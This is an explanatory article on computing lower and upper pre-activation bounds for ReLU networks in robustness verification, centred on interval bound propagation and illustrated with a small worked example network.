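# Lower and upper bounds on neural network activations before a ReLU

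## What is a pre-activation bound?

A pre-activation bound is a pair of numbers that enclose the input to a neuron's activation function for every network input in a given set. Programs that prove properties of neural networks rely on these bounds, typically one pair per neuron, and what they can prove depends heavily on how close the numbers are to the true minimum and maximum. Most of these networks are feed-forward and use the rectified linear unit (ReLU) as their activation function.

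### ReLU networks

A feed-forward network is a chain of layers, each of which turns one vector of numbers into another. A linear layer computes

z = Wa + b,

where a is the output of the previous layer (or the network input, for the first layer), W is a matrix of weights and b is a vector of biases. Training sets W and b; after that they are constants. Each entry of z is the pre-activation of one neuron. The activation function then acts on each entry separately: ReLU(z) = max(z, 0) keeps a positive number and replaces a negative one with zero. The result is the post-activation, which is the next layer's a. The last layer usually has no ReLU, so the network's outputs can be negative. Convolutional layers, common in image recognition, fit the same description. As Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, points out, a convolution is a linear layer in which many weights are zero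 and others share a value.

Notation varies between papers, which can mislead readers. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2020) uses ẑ for the value before activation and z for the value after it. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) puts the hat on the value after activation.

A neuron is active at a given input if its pre-activation is positive, and inactive otherwise. If the state of every neuron is fixed, each ReLU is either the identity or zero, so the network is a linear function of its input plus a constant. A ReLU network is therefore piecewise linear, and it is difficult to analyze because it can have so many pieces.

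### The verification problem

No one can define mathematically which arrays of pixels show a dog, so no one can prove that an image classifier is fully correct. Albarghouthi (2021) makes this point in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* and turns to properties that can be stated precisely. The most studied is robustness. A network is robust on an image it labels correctly if no change of at most ε per pixel alters the label, where ε is a small number.

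The images that such a change can produce form an input box, a set in which each coordinate has its own lower and upper limit. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.1, a pixel of 0.5 can take any value from 0.4 to 0.6, and a pixel of 0.95 any value from 0.85 to 1. The classifier computes a score y_j for each class j and picks the class with the highest score. Many classifiers then convert the scores to probabilities with softmax, but a verifier can ignore this step because it preserves their order. The classifier still picks the correct label c after every allowed change if y_c − y_j stays positive for every other class j. With ten classes, this gives nine inequalities, each linear in the outputs, that must hold over the whole input box.

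Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, check any such inequality by appending a linear layer that computes the function in question and finding the sign of the new output's minimum over the box. Since the network's last layer is also linear, the two layers merge into one, and the difference y_c − y_j becomes the pre-activation of a neuron whose weights are row c minus row j of the last weight matrix. A lower bound above zero on that pre-activation is enough to prove that y_c > y_j throughout the box.

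Properties outside image recognition take the same form. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) worked on 45 small networks for ACAS Xu, a prototype aircraft collision avoidance system. Each network had five inputs and 300 ReLUs. One property they considered was that the network advises a strong right turn if another aircraft is near and approaching from the left.

### A running example

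A network small enough to check by hand makes the definitions concrete. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, two hidden layers of two neurons each, and one output:

- z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂
- z₃ = a₁ + a₂ − 3.5 and z₄ = a₁ − a₂
- y = 2.2 − a₃ − a₄

with aᵢ = ReLU(zᵢ) throughout. The property to prove is that y is positive for every input in the box.

At the input (1, 0.5), for instance, z₁ = 1.5 and z₂ = 0.5, and both pass through their ReLUs unchanged. Then z₃ = −1.5 and z₄ = 1, so a₃ = 0, a₄ = 1 and y = 1.2. The property holds at this input, but infinitely many others remain unchecked.

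A short argument covers them all. If z₁ and z₂ are both positive, a₁ + a₂ equals 2x₁, which is at most 2. Otherwise, at most one of a₁ and a₂ is above zero, and neither can exceed 2. So a₁ + a₂ never exceeds 2, z₃ never exceeds −1.5, and a₃ is always zero. Since a₄ is at most 2, y is at least 0.2, with equality at the corner (1, 1), so the property is true with a margin of 0.2. Real networks don't allow such a short argument, and the example is useful because a general method may or may not give the same result.

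### Sound, tight and stable

Lower and upper pre-activation bounds for a neuron are numbers l and u with l ≤ z ≤ u for every input in the set. A bound is sound if no input in the set violates it. It is tight if it is close to the true minimum or maximum, and exact if it equals that value. For z₁ in the example, (−5, 5) is sound but loose, and (−2, 2) is exact. The pair (−1.9, 1.9) is closer to the exact bounds than (−5, 5) is, but it is unsound because the input (1, 1) gives z₁ = 2.

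Soundness is not negotiable, because proofs rest on it, while tightness is a matter of degree and cost.

The signs of l and u matter most because they determine whether a neuron is stable. If l ≥ 0, the neuron is active for every allowed input, and its ReLU returns its input unchanged. If u ≤ 0, the neuron is always inactive and outputs zero. In both cases the neuron is stable, and a verifier can replace its ReLU with a linear function without any error. If l < 0 < u, the neuron is unstable. Definitions differ slightly at the boundary. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026), for example, counts a neuron as active only if l > 0, but this doesn't change the ReLU's output, because max(z, 0) also equals z when z = 0.

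The exact bounds for the running network are:

| Pre-activation | Exact lower bound | Exact upper bound | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ | −2 | 2 | unstable |
| z₂ | −2 | 2 | unstable |
| z₃ | −3.5 | −1.5 | stable, inactive |
| z₄ | −2 | 2 | unstable |
| y | 0.2 | 2.2 | output, no ReLU |

Whether a verifier can treat a neuron as stable depends on the verifier's bounds as well as on the network. An upper bound of 1 for z₃ would be sound, but a verifier using it would have to treat that neuron as unstable.

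### Why sampling is not enough

A sound range [l, u] must contain the neuron's true range of pre-activations. Running the network on many inputs and recording each neuron's smallest and largest pre-activation usually gives a range that is too narrow, because the recorded values can't lie outside the true range and usually don't reach its ends.

This error can invalidate a proof. Suppose a neuron has pre-activation x₁ + x₂ − 1.95 over the same box as before. It is active only in a triangle at the corner (1, 1), which covers 1/3,200 of the box. A thousand random inputs all miss the triangle about 73% of the time. The sampled upper bound is then negative, so the neuron looks stable, and a verifier that relied on this bound would remove a neuron that can be active.

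Random sampling becomes much less likely to get near the maximum as the number of inputs grows. The sum of ten inputs between −1 and 1 has a maximum of 10, but only about one random point in 3.7 billion gives a sum above 9. A regular grid could in principle give a sound bound, since a ReLU network's values change at a limited rate between grid points. But using ten values per pixel for a 28 by 28 pixel image would require 10⁷⁸⁴ grid points.

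Bunel and colleagues quote the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra on the limits of testing, which "shows the presence, not the absence of bugs". An earlier approach to certifying the collision avoidance system used 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues judged this insufficient to prove that a network has no faulty behaviour anywhere in its continuous input space. Sampling can still disprove a property by finding a single input with a negative output. It can also show how loose a sound upper bound might be, since the bound exceeds the true maximum by at most the gap between the bound and the sampled maximum.

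### Why exact bounds are hard to compute

In the first layer, exact bounds over a box are easy to find because each pre-activation is a linear function of inputs that vary independently. A simplified version of a construction from *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) shows why exact bounds are harder to find in the second layer.

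Take any graph, that is, a set of nodes with edges between some of them. Give each node i an input xᵢ between 0 and 1. For each edge between nodes i and j, put two neurons in the first layer, with pre-activations xᵢ − xⱼ and xⱼ − xᵢ. After the ReLUs, one of the two is zero and the other is the distance between the inputs, so together they add up to |xᵢ − xⱼ|. Now let one neuron in the second layer sum everything:

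z = Σ |xᵢ − xⱼ|, over all edges.

This sum is a convex function, so its maximum over the box is reached at a corner. At each corner, every xᵢ is 0 or 1, which divides the nodes into two groups, and z is the number of edges between the groups. The exact upper bound on z is therefore the largest number of edges that any division of the nodes can cut. Finding this number, called the maximum cut, is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false.

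Froese, Grillo and Skutella allowed edge weights of either sign and proved that verification is coNP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. Their result holds for every input set that contains an open set, however small, so a smaller ε does not remove the worst case. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025), Froese, Grillo and colleagues proved that even approximating a ReLU network's maximum within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard.

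The brute-force method lists every region on which the network is linear and solves a linear program in each. For ℓ layers, at most n neurons per layer and d inputs, this takes about n^((ℓ−1)d) steps, up to a polynomial factor. The 2025 paper shows that this is essentially optimal under a standard conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The number of steps is manageable with two inputs, as in the running example, but not with 784 pixels.

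These are worst-case results, and trained networks can be far easier to bound than a network built to encode a graph problem. The results also concern exact bounds, or bounds with a guaranteed accuracy. One pass through the layers is enough to compute sound bounds without such a guarantee.

### Complete and incomplete verifiers

Verifiers handle this hardness differently. Liu and colleagues define a sound verifier as one that reports that a property holds only if it does. A complete verifier also never returns "unknown" and never reports a false violation. An incomplete verifier typically computes only sound but inexact bounds. If the lower bound on the output is positive, the property is proved. Otherwise, it remains undecided.

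Most complete verifiers for ReLU networks use some form of branch and bound. The method divides a verification problem into subproblems, for example by fixing a ReLU as active in one and inactive in the other, and computes a lower bound on the output in each. It discards subproblems whose bound is positive and divides the others again, until none remain or it finds a counterexample.

A complete verifier is guaranteed to settle every property only if it has unlimited time. In the worst case, according to *Clip-and-Verify* (2025), the amount of computation grows as 2^U, where U is the number of unstable neurons. Reluplex, the method of Katz and colleagues, is complete, yet on one property it ran out of time on 4 of the 45 aircraft networks. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe the scoring of the field's annual competition in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition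 (VNN-COMP 2025)*. A correct answer earned 10 points, a timeout or an "unknown" earned none, and a wrong answer lost 150. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines fast bounds with branch and bound.

### Where the idea comes from

Computing with ranges instead of single numbers is much older than neural networks. Archimedes showed that π lies between 223/71 and 22/7. Rosalind Cicely Young published rules for calculating with intervals in 1931, and in the 1950s several mathematicians, including Mieczyslaw Warmus, Teruo Sunaga and Ramon Moore, independently developed interval arithmetic. Moore's book *Interval Analysis* (1966) established it as a branch of numerical analysis. The main purpose of interval arithmetic was to track rounding and measurement errors. If one quantity lies in [1, 2] and another in [3, 5], their sum must lie in [4, 7] and the first minus the second in [−4, −1].

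Neural network verifiers began using the technique seriously around 2017. According to Katz and colleagues, earlier dedicated tools could handle only very small networks, such as those with one hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. Reluplex tightened its bounds during the search with an interval rule that treats positive and negative coefficients separately. Later that year, Bunel and colleagues described the version that became the standard starting point, which begins with the input box and computes a lower and an upper bound for each neuron, one layer at a time.

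## How does splitting the weights by sign give the bounds?

For each layer, interval bound propagation (IBP) takes a lower and an upper limit on each entry of a and computes limits on each entry of z = Wa + b. It handles positive and negative weights separately because raising an input lowers the output when the weight is negative. In the running network, z₂ = x₁ − x₂ falls when x₂ rises. Putting all the lower limits through the layer would give −1 − (−1) = 0 as the lower bound, and putting all the upper limits through would give 1 − 1 = 0 as the upper bound. Those bounds would mean that z₂ is zero throughout the box, but z₂ is 2 at the input (1, −1).

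### From one product to a whole layer

Suppose a can have any value from l to u. If w is positive, the product wa rises with a, so its largest value is wu and its smallest is wl. If w is negative, the product falls as a rises, so its largest value is wl and its smallest is wu. For example, if w = −3 and a is between 1 and 2, the largest product is −3, at a = 1, and the smallest is −6, at a = 2.

Let w⁺ = max(w, 0) and w⁻ = min(w, 0), so w = w⁺ + w⁻ and at least one of the two is zero. Whatever the sign of w, the largest value of wa is then w⁺u + w⁻l, and the smallest is w⁺l + w⁻u.

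A pre-activation is a sum of such products plus a bias. Adding up the largest values of the products gives an upper bound on the sum, and adding up the smallest values gives a lower bound. For a whole layer, let W⁺ contain the positive entries of W and W⁻ the negative ones, with zeros elsewhere. If l_prev and u_prev are the vectors of limits on a, the bounds are

u = W⁺u_prev + W⁻l_prev + b

l = W⁺l_prev + W⁻u_prev + b.

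The entries of W⁻ keep their minus signs. For z₂, the formulas give u = 1·1 + (−1)·(−1) = 2 and l = 1·(−1) + (−1)·1 = −2, which are the correct extremes.

Papers write these formulas in different ways. *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues, 2018) puts the vector to the left of the matrix, so its W is the transpose of the one here. *EnerGNN* (2026), which passes the bounds to a mixed-integer program, uses max and min instead of W⁺ and W⁻. Its upper bound is the bias plus the sum of max(wl, wu) over all the weights, and its lower bound has min in place of max. The resulting bounds are identical because the sign of w determines which product is larger.

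### Soundness and exactness

The bounds are sound because, for any a within its limits, each product lies between its smallest and largest values. Summing these inequalities and adding the bias to every side preserves them, so z lies between l and u. *BernBRS* (2026) uses the same argument in a proof about running the calculation backward.

For one linear layer over a box, each bound is also exact, because zᵢ reaches it at a corner of the box. For the upper bound on neuron i, set each aⱼ to its upper limit if the weight Wᵢⱼ is positive, and to its lower limit if the weight is negative. (If the weight is zero, either will do.) Every product Wᵢⱼaⱼ then takes its largest value at the same time, so zᵢ equals the upper bound. The opposite corner gives the lower bound. Liu and colleagues therefore write the formula with an equals sign, as the minimum and maximum of the pre-activation over the box.

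The argument works because the coordinates of a box vary independently, so every combination of upper and lower limits is allowed. In the first layer, the corner is an allowed network input, so the bounds are exact for the network. In later layers, the bounds are exact for the box used in the formulas, but that box may include values of a that no network input produces. The bounds remain sound for the network but can be loose.

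### Unreachable points in the box

Even when the bounds on every neuron are exact, together they can include combinations of values that the layer cannot produce. In the running network, z₁ and z₂ both have exact bounds of −2 and 2, which describe a square that includes the point (2, 2). The layer cannot produce that point, because z₁ reaches 2 only at the input (1, 1) and z₂ reaches 2 only at (1, −1).

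The reachable pairs are those with |z₁| + |z₂| ≤ 2, because |x₁ + x₂| + |x₁ − x₂| is always twice the larger of |x₁| and |x₂|. They form a diamond with an area of 8 inside a square with an area of 16, so half of the square is unreachable. The unreachable share can be much greater. If a layer has more neurons than the network has inputs, which is common when there are only a few inputs, the reachable set has zero volume inside the box.

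A box is still convenient because it needs only two numbers per neuron. Liu and colleagues note that methods that follow the true shape track the dependencies between neurons, but that the resulting high-dimensional polytopes can be inefficient to manipulate.

### Centre and radius

An interval can also be described by its midpoint and half its width. For the limits on a, let

μ = (u_prev + l_prev)/2 and r = (u_prev − l_prev)/2,

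so that u_prev = μ + r and l_prev = μ − r. Substituting these into the formula for the upper bound gives

u = W⁺(μ + r) + W⁻(μ − r) + b = (W⁺ + W⁻)μ + (W⁺ − W⁻)r + b.

The first bracket is W. The second is |W|, the matrix of absolute values, since subtracting a negative entry makes it positive. The lower bound works out in the same way with the sign of r reversed, so

u = Wμ + b + |W|r and l = Wμ + b − |W|r.

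The new centre is Wμ + b, the layer's output at the old centre. The new radius is |W|r, because moving aⱼ by at most rⱼ changes zᵢ by at most |Wᵢⱼ|rⱼ. The bias shifts the interval without changing its width.

This form needs two matrix-vector products, Wμ and |W|r. The sign-split form needs four: W⁺u_prev, W⁻l_prev, W⁺l_prev and W⁻u_prev. For a layer with 512 inputs and 512 neurons, this form takes about 524,000 multiplications and the sign-split form about 1,049,000. The sign-split form takes more because a standard dense matrix routine also multiplies the zeros in W⁺ and W⁻, which together have no more non-zero entries than W. A loop that checks the sign of each weight would also need only two multiplications per weight, but it would usually run more slowly than an optimized matrix routine.

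Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues use the centre-radius form for this reason in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018). They estimate that the whole calculation takes about as much computation as two forward passes (ordinary evaluations of the network), which is little enough to repeat at every training step. Both forms give the same bounds, except that rounding on a computer can make the last digits differ.

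### The ReLU step and the full pass

The ReLU never decreases as its input increases, so its smallest output over an interval is at the lower end and its largest is at the upper end. If z lies between l and u, then a lies between max(l, 0) and max(u, 0). These limits are exact for the interval.

A program converts the centre and radius back to lower and upper limits before each ReLU, because applying the ReLU to the old centre may not give the new one. For example, the ReLU turns [−2, 2], with centre 0 and radius 2, into [0, 2], with centre 1 and radius 1, but applying it to the old centre gives 0. Gowal and colleagues consider the extra work worthwhile because the matrix products usually take far more time.

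The full calculation is short:

```
input:  limits l, u of the input box
        weights W[k] and biases b[k] for layers k = 1, ..., K

for k = 1, ..., K:
    centre = W[k] * (u + l)/2 + b[k]
    radius = |W[k]| * (u - l)/2
    L[k] = centre - radius        # pre-activation bounds
    U[k] = centre + radius
    l = max(L[k], 0)              # limits after the ReLU
    u = max(U[k], 0)

return L, U
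```

The last layer has no ReLU, so its bounds are L[K] and U[K], and the program ignores the final values of l and u.

The program stores the bounds before applying the ReLU because the bounds after it don't show whether a neuron is stable. Every unstable neuron has a lower bound of zero after the ReLU, and a verifier that used this zero as a pre-activation bound would treat the neuron as always active. The function that Liu and colleagues publish can return either kind of bound, but it returns post-activation bounds by default.

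Soundness for the whole network follows by induction. The input lies in the input box by assumption. If a layer's input lies within its limits, the linear and ReLU steps each give sound limits on their results, so the next layer's input also lies within its limits. *TorchLean* (2026), a neural network library for the proof assistant Lean, applies this argument to any network whose operations form a graph without cycles. Each operation has its own soundness rule, and the induction covers an operation only after everything that feeds into it.

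The formulas also guarantee that tighter input bounds never produce looser output bounds. Since W⁺ has no negative entries and W⁻ has no positive ones, lowering an entry of u_prev or raising an entry of l_prev either narrows the interval for z or leaves it unchanged. The ReLU step has the same property. A tighter bound from any other method can therefore replace an interval bound in the middle of the network without loosening any later bound.

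### The running network

The first layer has weight rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), no bias, and inputs between −1 and 1. The input box has centre (0, 0) and radius (1, 1). The pre-activations z₁ and z₂ both have centre 0 and radius |1| + |±1| = 2, so they lie in [−2, 2]. After the ReLUs, the activations a₁ and a₂ lie in [0, 2].

In the second layer, z₃ = a₁ + a₂ − 3.5 has two positive weights. Its upper bound uses both upper limits, and its lower bound uses both lower limits:

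- upper bound: 2 + 2 − 3.5 = 0.5
- lower bound: 0 + 0 − 3.5 = −3.5

For z₄ = a₁ − a₂, the weight on a₂ is negative, so the limits of a₂ trade places:

- upper bound: 2 − 0 = 2
- lower bound: 0 − 2 = −2

After the ReLUs, a₃ lies in [0, 0.5] and a₄ in [0, 2]. Both have a weight of −1 in y = 2.2 − a₃ − a₄, so the lower bound on y is 2.2 − 0.5 − 2 = −0.3, and the upper bound is 2.2.

| Pre-activation | Interval bounds | Exact bounds |
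|---|---|---|
| z₁ | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] |
| z₂ | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] |
| z₃ | [−3.5, 0.5] | [−3.5, −1.5] |
| z₄ | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] |
| y | [−0.3, 2.2] | [0.2, 2.2] |

The lower bound on y is negative, so IBP does not prove that y is positive. An incomplete verifier that used only these bounds would therefore return "unknown".

The upper bound of 0.5 on z₃ is loose, and the other nine bounds that IBP computes for z₁ to z₄ and y are either exact or depend on it. It comes from the corner a₁ = a₂ = 2, which is impossible because z₁ and z₂ can't both be 2 at the same time. As a result, z₃ looks unstable although the neuron is always inactive, and the calculation subtracts 0.5 from the lower bound on y even though a₃ is always zero. The lower bound on y is 0.2 minus the upper bound on a₃, so the proof only needs an upper bound on z₃ below 0.2, not the exact bound of −1.5 or even a stable neuron.

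Larger networks with ordinary training usually do no better. *TorchLean* includes a test on 30 verification problems for networks that classify handwritten digits. Interval bounds proved none, while CROWN, which bounds neurons by linear functions of the input, proved 6.

### Convolutions, pooling and residual additions

A convolution is a linear layer, so the same formulas apply. A program can compute the bounds without building the full weight matrix by running the convolution twice, once on the centres with the original kernel and the bias, and once on the radii with the absolute values of the kernel and no bias. Suppose a one-dimensional kernel has weights 1, −2 and 1 and no bias, and every pixel lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The centre of the result is 0.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 0 and the radius is 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.4, so the output lies in [−0.4, 0.4]. Zeros that pad the edge of an image have centre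 0 and radius 0.

Average pooling replaces a block of values with their mean. For a 2 by 2 block, this is a linear layer with four weights of 1/4. Since no weight is negative, the lower bound is the mean of the four lower limits and the upper bound is the mean of the four upper limits.

Max pooling is nonlinear, but its output never falls when an input rises, so the same reasoning as for the ReLU applies. Its lower bound is the maximum of the inputs' lower bounds, and its upper bound is the maximum of their upper bounds. Liu and colleagues point out that ReLUs can also express a maximum, as max(x, y) = ReLU(x − y) + y. This is convenient for a verifier that supports only ReLUs, but it gives looser bounds in interval arithmetic. If x and y both lie in [0, 1], the direct rule gives [0, 1]. With the ReLU form, x − y lies in [−1, 1] and its ReLU in [0, 1], so adding y gives [0, 2].

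In a residual network, some layers add their input to their output. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) states the rule for adding two intervals, which is to add their lower limits and add their upper limits. The result is sound, but it can be loose because the two terms depend on the same values. Suppose that a lies in [0, 2] and a layer adds −a/2 to it. The rule gives [0, 2] + [−1, 0] = [−1, 2], although the sum is a/2 and lies in [0, 1]. If the added branch is purely linear, as here, a program can avoid this looseness by adding the identity matrix to the branch's weights before splitting them. The single weight is then 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which gives [0, 1]. This generally doesn't work if the branch contains a ReLU.

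Splitting by sign also works when a layer computes an integral instead of a finite sum. Hsiang, George and Anandkumar (2026), in *Function-Space Certification for Neural Operators*, study networks that take a whole function as input and return another, such as the solution of a differential equation. Some of their layers multiply a hidden function by a kernel and integrate the product. To get an upper bound, they multiply the positive part of the kernel by the function's upper limit and the negative part by its lower limit, add the two products, and integrate. A computer can only approximate this integral, so they widen the result by a proven limit on the approximation error.

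### Inputs in an ℓp ball

The formulas so far assume an input box, but some robustness properties limit the total change to an image instead of the change to each pixel. Changes are usually measured with an ℓp norm. The ℓ₂ norm of a change is its Euclidean length, the ℓ₁ norm is the sum of the absolute changes, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change. An ℓp ball contains every input whose difference from a given input x₀ has an ℓp norm of at most ε, and for p = ∞ this ball is a box.

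For any other p, and with two or more inputs, the coordinates don't vary independently. A large change to one pixel leaves less room for changes to the others, so the corners of the surrounding box aren't in the ball. The exact bounds on a first-layer neuron with weights w and bias b are instead

w·x₀ + b ± ε‖w‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The ℓq norm is the dual of the ℓp norm. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018) defines the dual norm of w as the largest value of w·v over all vectors v whose original norm is at most 1. Multiplying the v that gives this largest value by ε gives the allowed change that raises the pre-activation most, and reversing that change lowers the pre-activation by the same amount. The bounds are exact because these two changes reach them.

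For z₁ = x₁ + x₂, with x₀ = (0, 0) and ε = 1, the three common cases are:

| Input set | Norm of the weights | Bounds on z₁ |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ ball (the input box) | ℓ₁: sum of absolute weights | ±2 |
| ℓ₂ ball (a disc) | ℓ₂: Euclidean length | ±√2, about ±1.41 |
| ℓ₁ ball (a diamond) | ℓ∞: largest absolute weight | ±1 |

For a box with equal sides, the dual-norm formula is the same as the centre-radius form, since |W|r is ε times the sum of the absolute weights in each row. But the centre of the box isn't always the original image. For example, a pixel of 0.95 that can range only from 0.85 to 1 has centre 0.925 and radius 0.075.

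After the first layer, the calculation continues with ordinary intervals. On the disc, a₁ and a₂ are at most √2, so z₃ is at most 2√2 − 3.5, or about −0.67, and its neuron is stable. The upper bound on z₄ is √2, so y is at least 2.2 − √2, or about 0.79. IBP therefore proves the property for every input in the disc. The published code of Liu and colleagues replaces any input set that isn't a box with the surrounding box before the first layer. Doing that here would return the lower bound on y to −0.3.

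The difference grows with the number of inputs. For a neuron with 784 weights of equal size, the ℓ₁ norm of the weights is 28 times the ℓ₂ norm, so enclosing an ℓ₂ ball in a box makes the first-layer interval 28 times as wide as necessary.

### Merging the last layer with the property

A verifier can find a lower bound on the difference between two class scores, y_c − y_j, by bounding each score separately and subtracting the upper bound on y_j from the lower bound on y_c. It can also subtract the row of weights for y_j from the row for y_c first, then apply the interval formula once. Gowal and colleagues call this elision of the last layer and show that the resulting bound is always at least as tight.

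The gain from merging comes from post-activations that affect both scores. When a program bounds the scores separately, it can use the lower limit of some aᵢ for y_c and the upper limit of the same aᵢ for y_j, although aᵢ has only one value for a given input. In centre-radius form, if aᵢ has weights w_c and w_j in the two scores, it adds (|w_c| + |w_j|)rᵢ to the radius of the difference when the scores are bounded separately, and |w_c − w_j|rᵢ when they are merged. These amounts are equal if the weights have opposite signs or one of them is zero. If the weights have the same sign, merging reduces the radius by twice the smaller absolute weight times rᵢ.

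Suppose the running network's y is the difference between two scores, 2.2 + a₃ + a₄ and 2a₃ + 2a₄. With a₃ in [0, 0.5] and a₄ in [0, 2], the first score is at least 2.2 and the second is at most 5, so bounding them separately gives y ≥ −2.8. Subtracting the weights first merges the scores into y = 2.2 − a₃ − a₄, which gives y ≥ −0.3 as before. This improves the bound by 2.5 and requires only one subtraction of weights, which a program can do for all the competing classes at once. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) does this in a standard IBP pass, which uses ε times the absolute weights in the first layer, sign splitting in the later ones, and a last weight matrix that already contains the score differences.

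Properties can also combine several inequalities. Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, express "at least one of these outputs is positive" by adding a max-pooling layer that returns the largest output. IBP's lower bound on this maximum is the largest of the outputs' lower bounds, so it proves the property only if one particular output is positive over the whole box. It fails when different outputs are positive in different parts of the box, even if those parts together cover the whole box.

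Any two linear layers with no ReLU between them can be merged in the same way. Xiao and colleagues extend the idea to neurons that the bounds have already shown to be active, since their ReLUs change nothing. In their example, an input x between 0 and 1 feeds two neurons with pre-activations x + 2 and −x + 2, and the output is the sum of the two post-activations. Ordinary interval arithmetic gives [2, 3] and [1, 2] for the neurons and [3, 5] for the output. Both neurons are always active, so the layers merge into (x + 2) + (−x + 2), which equals exactly 4. Merging takes more time and memory because a program must multiply matrices by matrices instead of by vectors. In the running network, z₁ and z₂ are both unstable, so this method cannot merge them, and the upper bound on z₃ stays at 0.5.

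## Why do interval bounds loosen from layer to layer?

Interval bounds loosen because IBP treats the inputs to each layer as independent, although they all depend on the same network inputs. For example, if x lies in [0, 1], then x − x is always zero, but interval subtraction gives [0, 1] − [0, 1] = [−1, 1] because it allows the two copies of x to differ. Numerical analysts call this the dependency problem. *InTAct* (2025) explains that it arises when a calculation treats each occurrence of a repeated variable separately.

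### Combinations that no input produces

In the running network, the interval upper bound on z₃ = a₁ + a₂ − 3.5 is 0.5 instead of −1.5 because it is calculated with a₁ = a₂ = 2. The two activations can't both be 2 because they share the input x₂, which must be 1 for a₁ to reach 2 and −1 for a₂ to reach 2.

The bound of 0.5 would be exact for a different network, in which a₁ and a₂ each had their own copies of x₁ and x₂. Similarly, if every path through any ReLU network had its own copy of the inputs, no value would be used twice, each layer's inputs would be independent, and IBP would be exact. The number of copies grows quickly with depth. For y, the running network would need eight independent inputs instead of two. IBP's lower bound of −0.3 on y requires separate copies of a₂, because a₂ must be 2 to make a₃ large and 0 to make a₄ large.

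The interval bounds on z₄ = a₁ − a₂ are exact, although z₄ depends on the same two neurons as z₃. The reachable pairs (a₁, a₂) form a triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2), while IBP uses the whole square from (0, 0) to (2, 2). Over the square, z₄ is largest at (2, 0) and smallest at (0, 2), and both points are in the triangle. But z₃ is largest at (2, 2), which is outside the triangle.

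Whether a bound is loose therefore depends on the weights. For a second-layer neuron with no bias and weights w₁ and w₂ on a₁ and a₂, the interval upper bound is exact unless both weights are positive. When both are positive, IBP gives 2w₁ + 2w₂, but the true maximum is twice the larger weight, so the bound is too high by twice the smaller weight.

### How the widths grow

In centre-radius form, a linear layer turns a vector of radii r into |W|r. The ReLU never widens an interval, so all growth in the radii comes from multiplying by |W| at each linear layer.

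The true spread grows more slowly than the interval bounds because positive and negative effects cancel. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) shows this for networks without ReLUs, where it is easiest to see. For two linear layers with weight matrices W₁ and W₂, and an input box of radius ε in every coordinate, the exact output radii are the row sums of |W₂W₁| times ε, while IBP gives the row sums of |W₂||W₁| times ε. Terms of opposite sign can cancel in the product W₂W₁, but IBP takes absolute values before multiplying, which prevents this cancellation.

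Without ReLUs, z₃ in the running network would be (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) − 3.5 = 2x₁ − 3.5, with a radius of 2. The effects of x₂ would cancel, but IBP would add them and give a radius of 4. Similarly, z₄ would be 2x₂, with a radius of 2, but IBP would give 4. With the ReLUs, the bounds on z₄ are exact because the ReLUs shrink the intervals for a₁ and a₂ from [−2, 2] to [0, 2], while the true range of z₄ happens to stay the same.

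Mao and colleagues prove that IBP is exact for every input box in a two-layer linear network only if, for each input and output, all paths between them have the same sign, so that none cancel. A path's sign is the sign of the product of its weights. Networks without negative weights satisfy this condition, and so do some others. The condition is very restrictive because, if W₂W₁ is a d by d matrix and no weight is zero, only 2d − 1 of its d² signs can be chosen freely. For d = 512, that is 1,023 out of 262,144.

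The same loss can be described geometrically as the wrapping effect. A linear layer can turn a box into a tilted shape, and IBP wraps that shape in a new upright box before the next layer. Suppose each of eight linear layers rotates the plane by 45 degrees. Together they make a full turn, so a square with radius 1 returns to where it started, but IBP multiplies the radius by √2 at each layer and ends with a radius of 16. *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* (2024) includes a theorem that this wrapping can make the bounds grow exponentially with depth even when the optimal bounds don't grow at all.

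Intervals can even grow without limit while the true values stay bounded. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) gives an example with a recurrent network, which applies the same layer at every time step. Its state is a pair of numbers. At each step the network rotates the state by 45 degrees, shrinks it to about 85% of its length and adds a small input of size at most ε. The length of the true state never exceeds about 4.7ε, but the interval radius after t steps is 2.5ε(1.2ᵗ − 1), which is about 22,700ε after 50 steps.

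Xie and Alanwar also show that intervals lose no precision from one step to the next if the matrix applied to the state has no negative entries or is diagonal. This covers Mamba, a widely used sequence model whose matrices are diagonal. Interval bounds on Mamba can still be loose, but the looseness comes from computing each step's coefficients, not from repeating the step.

### An estimate for random weights

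It is simple to work out how fast the intervals grow in a newly initialised network. He initialisation, a standard choice for ReLU networks, draws each weight independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2/n, where n is the number of inputs to the neuron. The biases start at zero. We assume that n = 512 in every layer, which is a realistic width.

The average absolute value of such a weight is √(2/n) · √(2/π) = 2/√(πn), or about 0.05. A neuron's radius is the sum of n absolute weights, each multiplied by the radius of one input. If those inputs have average radius r, the neuron's average radius is

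n · 2/√(πn) · r = 2√(n/π) · r ≈ 25.5r.

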